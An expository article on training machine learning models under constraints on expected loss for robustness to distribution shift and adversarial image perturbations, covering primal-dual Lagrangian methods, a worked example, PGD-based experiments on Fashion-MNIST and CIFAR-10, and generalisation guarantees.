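# Robustness to distribution shift and adversarial perturbation as constraints on expected loss

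## How a robustness requirement becomes a limit on expected loss

Robustness is a machine learning model's capacity to keep working on data unlike its training data. The difference can arise without anyone intending it, as when a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images come out slightly darker, or it can be deliberate, as when a spammer rewords a message until the filter lets it through. Developers commonly mix altered data into the training set or add a term to the training objective, then measure how robust the resulting model is. Alternatively, they can set a limit on the model's average loss on the altered data before training, then look for the model that performs best on ordinary data while staying within that limit.

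Statisticians have long used limits of this sort. In their 1933 theory of hypothesis tests, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson capped the rate of one kind of error and minimised the rate of the other. Doing the same with neural networks is harder. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020) stated the problem in general form and gave a training procedure for it in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*.

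### Expected loss and its estimate

A model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, such as a photograph, into a prediction. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, the adjustable numbers chosen during training. A loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y)$ scores the prediction against the correct answer $y$, and worse predictions get higher scores. The simplest loss for a classifier is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Training usually uses a smoother loss, the cross-entropy, which rises as the model assigns less probability to the correct label.

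A data distribution $D$ specifies how likely each pair of input and answer is. The expected loss is the average of the loss over that distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute the expected loss for real photographs, because nobody knows $D$. Developers instead average the loss over a sample of $N$ pairs. With the 0-or-1 loss, this average is the model's error rate on the sample, which estimates the expected loss, its error rate over all of $D$. For model classes of bounded complexity, the usual bound on the gap between the two shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving the bound takes four times the data.

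### The general problem

Robustness requirements bring in several distributions at once. For average losses, the problem that Chamon and Ribeiro posed reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\big[\ell_0(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[\ell_i(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The goal is to find the weights with the lowest expected loss on $D_0$ among those whose expected loss on each $D_i$ is at most $c_i$. The symbols stand for the following.

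- $D_0$ is the nominal distribution, the ordinary data on which the developer mainly wants the model to do well.
- $D_1,\dots,D_m$ are the constraint distributions. Each describes the shifted or perturbed data behind one requirement, and $m$ counts the requirements.
- $\ell_0$ is the loss on ordinary data and $\ell_i$ the loss in requirement $i$. For robustness they are often the same function.
- $c_i$ is the constraint level, in the same units as $\ell_i$.

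A model is feasible if it meets every constraint, and the problem is feasible if at least one such model exists. If a developer sets the constraints too strictly, no choice of $\theta$ satisfies them all.

A limit on an expected loss is harder to enforce than a limit on the size of the weights. A program can check the size of the weights exactly and scale them back when they exceed the limit. It can't check an expected loss exactly because, as Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, the constraint depends on unknown distributions. Training has to estimate each constraint from its own sample of $N_i$ pairs. When $D_i$ describes a rare part of the population, $N_i$ may be far smaller than $N_0$, and the requirement then depends on the least reliable estimate in the problem.

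The formula limits an average, so a model can satisfy it with almost no loss on most shifted inputs and a very high loss on a few. Chamon and Ribeiro's full statement therefore also allows pointwise constraints, which hold on almost every input. The objective doesn't have to be the loss on ordinary data, since the developer can cap whichever loss is most important to limit. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, minimise the loss under attack and cap the loss on ordinary data.

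### Data that stay put and data that follow the model

In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) use $D_i$ for both distribution shifts and adversarial perturbations, although the two lead to different training problems.

Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment data that does not depend on the model being trained. The hospital's new scanner produces the same images whichever model is used. So $D_1$ stays fixed while $\theta$ changes, and the hospital can collect and label a few thousand images from the new machine once, then reuse them at every step of training. Collecting the data may be slow or expensive (the scanner may not have arrived yet), but once the hospital has the sample, it can estimate the constraint by averaging the loss over those images.

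An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, within an allowed set, that someone chooses in order to raise the loss of the particular model. The spammer's wording works against this filter. Retrain the filter and the old wording may fail, at which point the spammer looks for another. For images, the usual allowed set $\Delta$, the perturbation set, contains all changes of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel, and the requirement becomes:

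$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_0}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]\le c$$

The maximum is taken inside the average, and the $\delta$ that attains it depends on $\theta$. The perturbed images $x+\delta$ therefore follow a distribution $D_1(\theta)$ that changes each time training updates the weights. No fixed dataset of worst-case images can be prepared in advance, so training must repeatedly generate new ones against the current model.

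Finding the perturbation $\delta$ that maximizes the loss is hard. The loss as a function of $\delta$ generally has many local peaks, and gradient-based attacks are not guaranteed to reach the highest. One such attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), climbs the loss in small steps and returns to the allowed set after each one. Robey and colleagues add that this search lacks an advantage of ordinary training. A network has far more weights than it needs to fit its data, which tends to make good solutions easy to reach. An attacker can change only the pixels, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has just 3,072 values, compared with millions of weights in the network.

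An attack finds a perturbation in the allowed set, but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss it produces is at most the true maximum. A model that stays under $c$ against a weak attack may well exceed $c$ against a stronger one. Testing on more images does not correct this underestimate. Under a fixed shift, by contrast, sampling error can go in either direction and shrinks as the sample grows.

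Chamon and colleagues make the same distinction. When the distribution is fixed beforehand, the constraint formulates a problem of out-of-distribution generalisation, while an adversarial distribution depends on the model and can be difficult even to sample from. They therefore sample from the distribution that a known attack generates, and claim robustness against that distribution only. Under these definitions, if a developer attacks one finished model, saves the altered images and trains a second model on them, the images are a distribution shift for the second model, because they do not change as it trains.

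The adversarial requirement can also be stated with a distribution in place of the maximum. Robey and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, minimising the worst-case loss is equivalent to minimising the expected loss under the most damaging *distribution* of perturbations for each input. In one standard setting, the density of that distribution at $\delta$ is proportional to the amount by which the model's loss at $x+\delta$ exceeds a threshold, and is zero where the loss is below the threshold. The distribution therefore depends on $\theta$ through the model's loss.

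### Fixing a weight or fixing a level

The most common way to train for a requirement is the penalty method. The developer picks a weight $w$ in advance and minimises a single sum:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{D_1}[\ell_1]$$

This fits into any training program without extra components. However, $w$ sets the trade-off rate between the two losses rather than the required level of $\ell_1$, so the developer learns what level of $\ell_1$ that rate produces only after training.

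Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, gather the arguments against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. One is that tuning the penalties takes a lot of computation. In an example they reproduce from earlier work, at least half of a network's weights must be zero, and finding the right penalty by repeated halving took seven complete training runs. A penalty weight that works for one network often fails for another, and having several requirements multiplies the amount of searching because their penalty weights interact.

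A stated limit also makes the training team more accountable. Raising $c$ from 0.25 to 0.40 visibly relaxes a requirement. Lowering $w$ from 2 to 1 relaxes it too, but the change looks like routine tuning, and nobody can check the result against a stated level. This argument is strongest when someone outside the training team, such as a regulator or a customer, set the level. It is weaker when the team picked $c$ by trial and error, as Chamon and colleagues did in their robustness experiments.

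### The Lagrangian and the training loop

Constrained training keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights change. Its central object is the Lagrangian:

$$L(\theta,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{D_0}[\ell_0]+\sum_{i=1}^m \lambda_i\big(\mathbb{E}_{D_i}[\ell_i]-c_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a dual variable, the weight that training currently gives to constraint $i$. When the dual variables are fixed, minimising $L$ over $\theta$ is the penalty method, since the terms $\lambda_i c_i$ do not depend on $\theta$. The levels $c_i$ affect $\theta$ only through the updates to the dual variables.

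Choosing the dual variables $\lambda$ to maximise $L$ enforces the constraints. If a model violates a constraint, the bracket is positive, so increasing the corresponding dual variable raises $L$ without limit. If the model satisfies every constraint, the largest possible value of $L$ is the nominal loss. Minimising this maximum over $\theta$ therefore solves the constrained problem. In practice, training reverses the order. It finds the best model for given dual variables, then adjusts the dual variables in the direction that raises $L$.

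This order helps when models have non-convex losses. The dual function is the lowest value of $L$ over all models, as a function of $\lambda$. For each fixed model, $L$ is a straight line in $\lambda$, and the minimum of a family of straight lines is always concave, however irregular the losses are. Any local maximum in the search over dual variables is therefore a global one, and all the difficulty is in the inner problem, which is a standard training run.

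Primal-dual training alternates the two moves. In the version of Chamon and colleagues it goes as follows.

1. Set every dual variable to zero, so that the first round is ordinary training on nominal data.
2. Train the model on $L$ with the dual variables held still.
3. For each constraint, average the loss over a sample from $D_i$ and subtract $c_i$. A positive result is a violation, a negative one is slack.
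4. Add the result, times a step size $\eta$, to $\lambda_i$. If this makes $\lambda_i$ negative, set it to zero. Go back to step 2.

A dual variable therefore rises while the model violates its constraint and falls when there is slack. With a step size of zero, it stays at its starting value and the procedure reduces to the penalty method. For an adversarial constraint, the samples in steps 2 and 3 have to come from attacks on the current model, but for a distribution shift they can come from the same files every time.

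Training a network to completion in every round would take too much computation, so practitioners update the dual variables more often, for instance once per pass through the data. The convergence proofs don't cover this shortcut, though Chamon and colleagues saw good results with it. Maintaining the dual variables adds little time. Ramirez and colleagues found that constrained training took 5.2% longer than penalised training on one task (5.68 seconds against 5.40) and 1.6% longer on another (8.30 minutes against 8.17). Neither task involved attacks, which add computation under either method.

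### A worked example

Suppose the model has a single parameter $\theta$. Its expected loss is $\theta^2$ on nominal data, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$, and $(\theta-1)^2$ on shifted data, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$. The robustness constraint requires the expected loss on shifted data to be at most 0.25.

The constraint holds for $\theta$ between 0.5 and 1.5. The nominal loss grows as $\theta$ moves away from 0, so the best feasible choice is $\theta=0.5$, with a nominal loss of 0.25. The shifted loss there is also 0.25, the maximum the constraint allows.

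The Lagrangian is $\theta^2+\lambda\,[(\theta-1)^2-0.25]$. Setting its derivative in $\theta$ to zero gives $2\theta+2\lambda(\theta-1)=0$, or $\theta=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This equals 0.5 only when the dual variable $\lambda$ is 1. The result agrees with the complementary slackness condition in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization*. When the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, a constraint with a positive dual variable holds with equality, and a constraint with room to spare has a dual variable of zero.

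Nobody has to know the value 1 beforehand. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the loop runs like this:

| Round | $\lambda$ before | $\theta=\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | Shifted loss | Loss minus 0.25 | $\lambda$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.429 | 0.327 | 0.077 | 0.827 |

The first round trains on nominal data alone and violates the constraint by a wide margin, so the dual variable $\lambda$ rises sharply. In the second round, the violation and the adjustment to $\lambda$ are both about a tenth as large. Each later round closes a little over a quarter of the remaining distance to 1. With a step size of 2, $\lambda$ would overshoot 1. It would rise to 1.5 in the first round, which would move the model to 0.6 and reduce the shifted loss to 0.16. The resulting slack of 0.09 would then lower $\lambda$ to 1.32.

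Only a fixed penalty of $w=1$ meets the limit exactly. With $w=0.5$, $\theta=0.333$ and the shifted loss is 0.444, well above the limit. With $w=2$, the shifted loss is 0.111, well below the limit, but the nominal loss is 0.444 when the constraint allows 0.25.

Now tighten the level to 0.16. The model has to come within 0.4 of 1, so $\theta=0.6$, the nominal loss rises to 0.36, and the dual variable becomes $0.6/0.4=1.5$. Other levels follow in the same way:

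| Level $c$ | $\theta$ | Nominal loss | Dual variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1.5 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 9 |

The last column gives the constraint's optimal dual variable. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, where the best nominal loss varies smoothly with the level, this variable equals the rate at which that loss rises as the level tightens. At 0.25 the rate is 1, so a small tightening raises the nominal loss by about the same amount. At 0.16 the rate is 1.5. Tightening from 0.25 to 0.16 raises the nominal loss by 0.11, an average rate of about 1.2, which lies between the two. At a level of 1 the rate is zero, because the model that is best on nominal data already meets the constraint. As the level approaches zero, the rate grows without bound. This fits the general picture in Hounie and colleagues,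 where the dual variable diverges as a requirement approaches the point at which no model can meet it.

A developer can also use the constraint's Lagrange multiplier to estimate how much sampling error matters. If the sample average understates the shifted loss by 0.001, training in effect uses a level that is looser by 0.001. This error matters more when the level is stricter, changing the nominal loss by about 0.001 at a level of 0.25 and by about 0.009 at a level of 0.01.

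The same toy model shows how adversarial samples become outdated during training. The shifted loss above is $(\theta+\delta)^2$ with $\delta$ fixed at $-1$. Suppose an adversary may instead choose any $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$. Against $\theta=-0.5$, the worst choice is $\delta=-1$. If training moves the model to $\theta=0.5$ and the developer still uses the stored value $-1$, the measured loss is 0.25, and the model appears to meet the constraint. But the worst choice is now $\delta=+1$, which gives a loss of 2.25. No $\theta$ meets a level of 0.25 against this adversary, because the lowest worst-case loss is 1, at $\theta=0$.

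### When the losses are not convex

In the worked example both losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so some fixed weight always reproduces the constrained solution. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Ramirez and colleagues give a small problem on which every fixed weight fails: minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x$ being at most, say, 0.5. The solution is $x=\pi/6$, where the objective is 0.866. But the weighted sum $\cos x+w\sin x$ bulges upward over the whole range, so its lowest points are at the ends. For $w$ below 1 the minimiser is $\pi/2$, where the constrained quantity is 1, twice the limit. For $w$ above 1 the minimiser is 0, where the constrained quantity is 0 but the objective is 1, its worst possible value.

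Updating the dual variables does not solve this by itself. At the best dual value, $\lambda=1$, the two ends tie, and exact minimisation would move the model back and forth between them. Ramirez and colleagues recover $\pi/6$ only after damping the updates with a PI controller, which sets the dual variable from both the current violation and the accumulated past ones.

The warning may apply less to large networks than the example suggests, because the example involves a single number $x$ rather than a rich class of functions. Chamon and colleagues prove that for classification the gap between the constrained problem and its dual vanishes, even with non-convex losses, if the class of functions is rich enough and no single input has positive probability. A gap remains for a real network, but it shrinks as the network approximates that rich class more closely. Hounie and colleagues accordingly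 treat penalties and constraints as nearly equivalent for sufficiently expressive models.

In either case, finding the right weight remains difficult. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a two-class problem, requiring the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for the dual variable. None of the penalties brought the average to the target. The 14 smallest left it between roughly 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 values reached 70%, and the other five were too small to get there in the time allowed. Accuracy at the target was 84%, against 74% for the nearest penalty that met the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a penalty that works, so the experiment measures tuning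 effort and does not show that penalties cannot succeed. In robust training, a single good weight may not exist. Chamon and colleagues saw the dual variable of one adversarial constraint rise above 200 early in training and finish between 0 and 0.5.

A weakness that is harder to fix is that good dual variables do not guarantee a good model. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) explains that several models may minimise the Lagrangian at the optimal dual variables, and some of them may be infeasible. In the cosine problem, for example, one minimiser violates the constraint and another overshoots it. Chamon and colleagues can guarantee feasibility, up to small errors, for a model drawn at random from all the rounds of training, but this does not guarantee that the particular model someone deploys is feasible. The problem has been milder in experiments. *Learning with Statistical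 Equality Constraints* reports that replacing the full inner minimisation with single gradient steps can yield feasible models that also perform well, without any extra procedure to recover them.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties instead of constraints for preferences, such as mildly favouring smaller weights, where no particular threshold separates acceptable from unacceptable. With constraints, small batches give noisy estimates of the violation, so dual variables can fluctuate instead of settling, and damping the fluctuations adds settings to tune. A requirement that holds on training data can also fail on new data, although penalties have that problem too.

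## Constraining the loss on attacked images: the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments

Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two small image collections that researchers often use to compare training methods. Fashion-MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Each has ten classes and a separate test set of 10,000 images. In 2020 Chamon and Ribeiro trained networks on both collections under a limit on the loss on attacked images, and a year later Chamon and colleagues examined CIFAR-10 more closely. Both papers use a ResNet18, an 18-layer image network with about 11 million weights, and pose the same problem:

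$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim A}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]\le c$$

Here $D$ is the distribution of ordinary images and $A$ is the adversarial distribution that results when an attack alters each image. The usual defence, adversarial training, minimises the loss on attacked images alone and often produces networks that do poorly on ordinary ones. Chamon and Ribeiro posed the constrained problem to avoid this.

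### Projected gradient descent

Both papers sample from $A$ with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Aleksander Madry and colleagues used to train robust networks in 2018. For an image $x$ with label $y$, the common version for per-pixel limits works as follows.

1. Pick a starting perturbation $\delta$ within the allowed range, usually at random.
2. Hold the network's weights still and compute how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter.
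3. Move every pixel by a step size $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ away from its original value, move it back to the edge of the allowed range. Do the same for any pixel that has become darker than black or brighter than white.
5. Return to step 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

Leaving out the black and white limits, each round applies the update

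$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big)$$

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon=0.04$ lets each pixel change by about 10 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

Chamon and Ribeiro tested their networks with an attack of 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/30$, using ten restarts and keeping the worst result. Restarts help because different starting points can lead to different local peaks of the loss. In training they used only five steps of size $\varepsilon/3$, without restarts. Both attacks can move a pixel the same total distance, $5\varepsilon/3$, but the training attack takes larger steps and can skip a peak that smaller steps would find.

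They weakened the training attack to save time. Each step of an attack runs the network forwards and then backwards. The test attack takes 500 of these runs per image and the training attack takes five. Attacking the 10,000 test images with the test attack takes 5 million runs, but they only do this once. Fashion-MNIST has 59,000 training images left after 1,000 are set aside for validation. Using the test attack on them would take 29.5 million runs per epoch (one round through the training images), for perhaps a hundred epochs.

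The constraint covers only the weaker attack, so we need the test results to see how much of the robustness carries over to the stronger one.

### Results on Fashion-MNIST

Without a constraint, the network classified 93.5% of clean test images correctly. Under the test attack with $\varepsilon=0.04$ it classified none of them correctly.

Chamon and Ribeiro then trained with the same $\varepsilon$ and a level of $c=0.4$. Clean accuracy fell to 88%, and accuracy under attack rose from zero to 85%. So robustness to five coarse steps carried over to fifty fine ones with restarts, but not to larger perturbations. At $\varepsilon=0.08$, accuracy was only 9%. Training at $\varepsilon=0.1$ with a looser level of 0.7 gave a more robust network, but clean accuracy fell further, to 84.6%, and accuracy still dropped abruptly at large enough perturbations.

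To make the decline more gradual, they drew $\varepsilon$ at random during training from a Beta distribution scaled to the range from 0 to 0.25, with a mean of about 0.07. Roughly a fifth of the draws fall below 0.04 and 7% exceed 0.12. The resulting network correctly classified close to 87% of clean images and 67% of images with perturbations of up to 0.12, three times the size at which the unconstrained network had failed completely.

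| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the test attack |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 93.5% | 0% at 0.04 |
| $\varepsilon=0.04$, $c=0.4$ | 88% | 85% at 0.04, 9% at 0.08 |
| $\varepsilon$ drawn at random, mean about 0.07 | close to 87% | 67% at 0.12 |

Drawing the perturbation size at random also changes the constraint, which then limits the average loss over all sizes rather than the average loss at one fixed size. Low losses on small perturbations can therefore offset high losses on large ones. That may suit a developer who expects mostly weak attacks. It fits less well when the attacker always uses the largest perturbation available, because those images come from a different distribution than the one in the constraint.

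### Results on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the unconstrained network reached 85.4% accuracy on clean test images. Under attack with $\varepsilon=0.01$, less than three brightness steps out of 255, accuracy fell below 15% (the 2020 paper reports 5%). The starting point was modest, since a ResNet18 usually exceeds 90% on clean CIFAR-10 images when the training data include shifted and mirrored copies.

Chamon and colleagues compared ordinary, adversarial and constrained training, and plotted clean accuracy against accuracy under attack to show the trade-off. They ran constrained training with $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and 0.02 and constraint levels of 0.1 and 0.4. Adversarial training raised accuracy under attack by up to a factor of four after 300 epochs, but it lowered clean accuracy. The constrained networks were also considerably more robust than the ordinary network, and they had higher clean accuracy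 than the adversarially trained ones. In the 2020 experiments, drawing $\varepsilon$ at random with a mean of about 0.02 matched the clean accuracy of training with a fixed $\varepsilon$ and improved accuracy against larger perturbations.

This is good evidence that adversarial training loses more clean accuracy than it has to, but weaker evidence for constraints in particular. Adversarial training never uses the clean images, so any method that trains on both clean and attacked images might improve on it. That includes a penalty method with a well-chosen weight, which the comparison did not test. Constrained training also took two to five times as many epochs as adversarial training, depending on how hard the constraint was to satisfy. The perturbations were small compared with the $8/255$ (about 0.031) that later comparisons on CIFAR-10 commonly allow.

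The levels are hard to interpret because $c$ limits the cross-entropy, and most people care about accuracy. If a network mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy on that image is at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. An average cross-entropy of 0.1 therefore allows errors on at most 14% of the attacked images, an average of 0.4 allows errors on up to 58%, and an average of 0.7 allows errors on all of them. The Fashion-MNIST network trained at 0.4 made errors on only 15% of attacked images, so the actual error rate can be far below the bound.

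### The dual variable during training

The large swing in the dual variable came from the CIFAR-10 run with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=0.1$. When the variable was above 200, attacked images carried more than 99% of the weight in the Lagrangian, so this was in effect adversarial training. Chamon and colleagues describe the adversary's influence at the end, when the variable was between 0 and 0.5, as almost nil. This slightly overstates the case, because at 0.5 the attacked images carry a third of the weight.

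Other researchers had already found that confining adversarial training to the early epochs can give more robust networks, but they had to decide when to stop. Here the dual updates produced a similar schedule without anyone specifying it.

The reported step sizes seem too small to explain the plotted dual variable, which is a problem for anyone trying to reproduce the run. Chamon and colleagues write that they updated the variable once per epoch using Adam, with step sizes of 0.001 and 0.0001. Adam rescales its updates so that each is roughly as large as the step size, so even at 0.001 the variable would need around 200,000 epochs to reach 200. Either the actual steps were larger or the plotted variable is on a different scale.

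Chamon and colleagues also tested whether the early phase has a lasting effect on the network. They started from the constrained network (a warm start) and trained it on the clean loss alone. It lost some robustness but remained more robust than a network trained on the same loss from random weights. On this dataset, networks with a low clean loss therefore differ in robustness, and training from random weights does not readily reach the more robust ones. Longer clean training might have removed part of the remaining advantage.

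### What the learning guarantee covers

These results are for particular networks and test images. Chamon and Ribeiro also wanted to know when a model that satisfies its constraints in training will satisfy them on new data. They started from probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A class of models is PAC learnable if, given enough examples, some algorithm can find a model whose expected loss is within a tolerance $\gamma$ of the best in the class, with probability at least $1-p$. The algorithm must be able to do this for any positive $\gamma$ and $p$ and any data distribution.

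Probably approximately correct constrained (PACC) learning adds a second condition. With probability at least $1-p$, the model must satisfy both of these:

- Its expected nominal loss is at most $\gamma$ above the lowest loss that any feasible model in the class can reach.
- Its expected loss on each constraint distribution $D_i$ is at most $c_i+\gamma$.

An ordinary PAC guarantee for a penalty method would cover only the weighted sum of the losses. The sum could match its predicted value even if the loss on attacked images was too high, because a low clean loss could offset it. The PACC definition rules this out by treating each requirement separately, although it still lets a model exceed every level by up to $\gamma$.

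Chamon and Ribeiro's first theorem states that a class is PACC learnable exactly when it is PAC learnable, and that the number of examples needed from each distribution has the same form in both cases:

$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/p)}{\gamma^2}$$

$C$ is a constant. The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class is. For yes-or-no classifiers, it is the largest number of examples that the class can label in every possible way. Cutting the failure probability from 5% to 0.5% adds only 2.3 to the numerator.

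The formula gives no useful number for the networks in the experiments. The VC dimension of a neural network typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights, and a ResNet18 has 11 million weights but at most 60,000 training images. Such networks generalise much better than bounds of this type predict. The formula shows how the need for data scales, but it cannot certify the Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10 results.

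The theorem's 2020 proof also has a problem, because it does not allow for the possibility that sampling error excludes the best model. The proof relies on a natural training rule that replaces every expected loss with a sample average and solves the constrained problem on the sample. In the later paper, Chamon and colleagues constructed a case where this rule almost never works. Two candidate models, with nominal losses of 1/16 and 1/8, are both feasible, so the right choice is the one with 1/16. But that model lies exactly on the limit of two constraints, and the same random quantity determines the sampling error in both. The model appears to violate one constraint when the quantity's sample average is positive and the other when it is negative, so training rejects the better model however large the sample is.

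### The duality gap

The later paper avoids the flawed rule by working with the dual problem, which primal-dual training also tries to solve. Its main theorem compares $P^\star$, the lowest expected nominal loss of any feasible model, with $\hat D^\star$, the highest value of the dual function when sample averages replace expected losses. Their difference is the empirical duality gap.

The cosine problem from the previous section (minimise $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below 0.5) has a large duality gap even without sampling error. Its constrained minimum is 0.866. At $\lambda=1$ the Lagrangian is $\cos x+\sin x-0.5$, which is lowest at both ends of the range, where it equals 0.5. No other $\lambda$ gives a higher minimum, so the dual value is 0.5 and the gap is 0.366.

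Now suppose $x$ can depend on the input, and that it equals $0$ on half of the inputs and $\pi/2$ on the other half. The average sine is then 0.5, which meets the limit, and the average cosine is also 0.5, which equals the dual value, so the gap is closed. This works only if the class of functions is rich enough to behave differently on different inputs and the inputs can be divided in any proportion, which is impossible if a single input has a large probability. Chamon and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes for classification with non-convex losses under essentially these conditions.

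A real network can only approximate such patchwork functions, and training sees only a sample. With high probability, the theorem bounds the resulting gap by

$$|P^\star-\hat D^\star|\ \le\ (1+\Lambda)\,(M\nu+\zeta)$$

The right-hand side depends on three properties of the problem.

- **Richness of the model class.** The number $\nu$ is the largest average distance between a function in the idealised rich class and the nearest function the network can represent. $M$ measures how fast the loss changes when the model's output changes. Larger networks have a smaller $\nu$.
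- **Sample error.** The number $\zeta$ bounds the difference between a sample average and the expected loss, for every model in the class at once. For a class with a VC dimension of 100, losses between 0 and 1, and 99% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 0.15 with 50,000 examples and 0.08 with 200,000.
- **Size of the dual variables.** $\Lambda$ is the largest sum of the dual variables across the different versions of the dual problem in the proof. Strict constraints make it large.

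The size of the dual variables multiplies the other two errors. In the worked example with one parameter, the dual variable was 1 at a level of 0.25 and 9 at a level of 0.01. If $M\nu+\zeta$ were 0.01 in both cases and we used these values as $\Lambda$, the bound would be 0.02 at the looser level and 0.10 at the stricter one. To keep $\Lambda$ finite, the theorem assumes that some model satisfies every constraint with a margin $\xi$. $\Lambda$ is then at most $B/\xi$, where $B$ is the largest possible loss. The case with two candidates violates this assumption because neither candidate has any margin under one of the constraints.

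Enlarging the network lowers $\nu$ but raises the VC dimension and with it $\zeta$. This is the familiar trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. A developer with little data can use a smaller network or, in a constrained problem, relax the constraint levels. Either will make the result more reliable on new data.

The theorem also guarantees that, at the best dual variables, at least one minimiser of the sampled Lagrangian has an expected loss of at most $c_i+\zeta_i$ on each constraint distribution $D_i$, where $\zeta_i$ is the sample error for $D_i$. This bound does not involve $\Lambda$, so strict levels weaken the guarantee on nominal loss but not the one on the constraints.

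### Attacked images are not a fixed sample

All of this assumes that each constraint sample comes from a fixed distribution, independently of the model. PGD violates this assumption because it computes each perturbation from the current weights. Chamon and Ribeiro acknowledge the dependence. To address it, they updated the dual variable slowly, so that the network hardly changed between dual updates, and they saw no instability. This addresses whether training is stable, but the theorem still does not cover the attacked images.

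One way to recover a fixed distribution is to treat the attack as part of the loss, so that the new loss on a clean image is the original loss after PGD has perturbed that image. The sample then consists of clean images, which do not depend on the model. But the new loss depends on the network's behaviour all around the image, and the theorem covers only losses that depend on the output at a single point. The new loss would need its own bound on the sample error, and $d$ could be much larger. PGD's output can also jump when the weights change slightly. Robey and colleagues begin from a similar formulation with the exact maximum in place of PGD, which leads them to ask how to sample from the worst-case distribution.

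The theorem also assumes that losses lie between 0 and $B$, but cross-entropy has no upper limit, with or without attacks, because a network can give the correct label a probability arbitrarily close to zero. A developer can fix this by capping the loss or keeping predicted probabilities away from zero.

A much simpler guarantee is available after training. Once the weights are frozen, running PGD on fresh test images produces samples from a fixed distribution, specific to this attack and this network. The 85% accuracy on 10,000 attacked Fashion-MNIST images then has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, whatever the VC dimension. This guarantee doesn't cover stronger attacks, and it comes too late to help choose the weights.

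### From a good value to a good model

Even with a fixed distribution, a small duality gap shows only that training has estimated the best achievable nominal loss accurately. A developer needs a model that achieves this loss and meets the constraints, and finding one from good dual variables is the problem of primal recovery. Chamon and colleagues say that their convergence theorem for the final round does not guarantee that the final model is near-optimal, or even approximately feasible.

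Their guarantee for a model drawn at random from all $T$ rounds is that its expected loss on each constraint distribution is at most

$$c_i+\zeta_i+\frac{2C'}{\eta T}$$

where $\eta$ is the dual step size and $C'$ is a constant. The last term follows from how the dual variable works. Each round adds $\eta$ times the violation to it, and resetting negative values to zero can only make it larger. Starting from zero, the variable after $T$ rounds is therefore at least $\eta$ times the sum of all the violations, which means that the average violation is at most $\lambda/(\eta T)$. As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average violation shrinks towards zero. In the worked example, where the step size was 1 and $\lambda$ approached 1, the average violation after 100 rounds is at most 0.01.

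The average over rounds can meet a limit even when many of the individual models exceed it. In the cosine problem, training that alternates between the two ends produces sines of 0 and 1. Their average is 0.5, which meets the limit, but every second model exceeds it by 0.5. To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would have to store the model from every round and draw one at random for each prediction. A hundred ResNet18 models, at about 45 megabytes each, would need about 4.5 gigabytes. The same image could also get a different label each time someone submitted it, which would be hard to justify in a medical or legal setting.

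In *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) measured how often a single iteration violates the constraints. They used COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, and required predictions to stay nearly the same when someone's recorded gender or race changes. After accuracy had settled, each constraint but one was violated in 30% to 45% of iterations, and at least one was violated in 85%. Stopping at an arbitrary iteration would therefore usually yield a model that violates at least one constraint, though the violation might be small.

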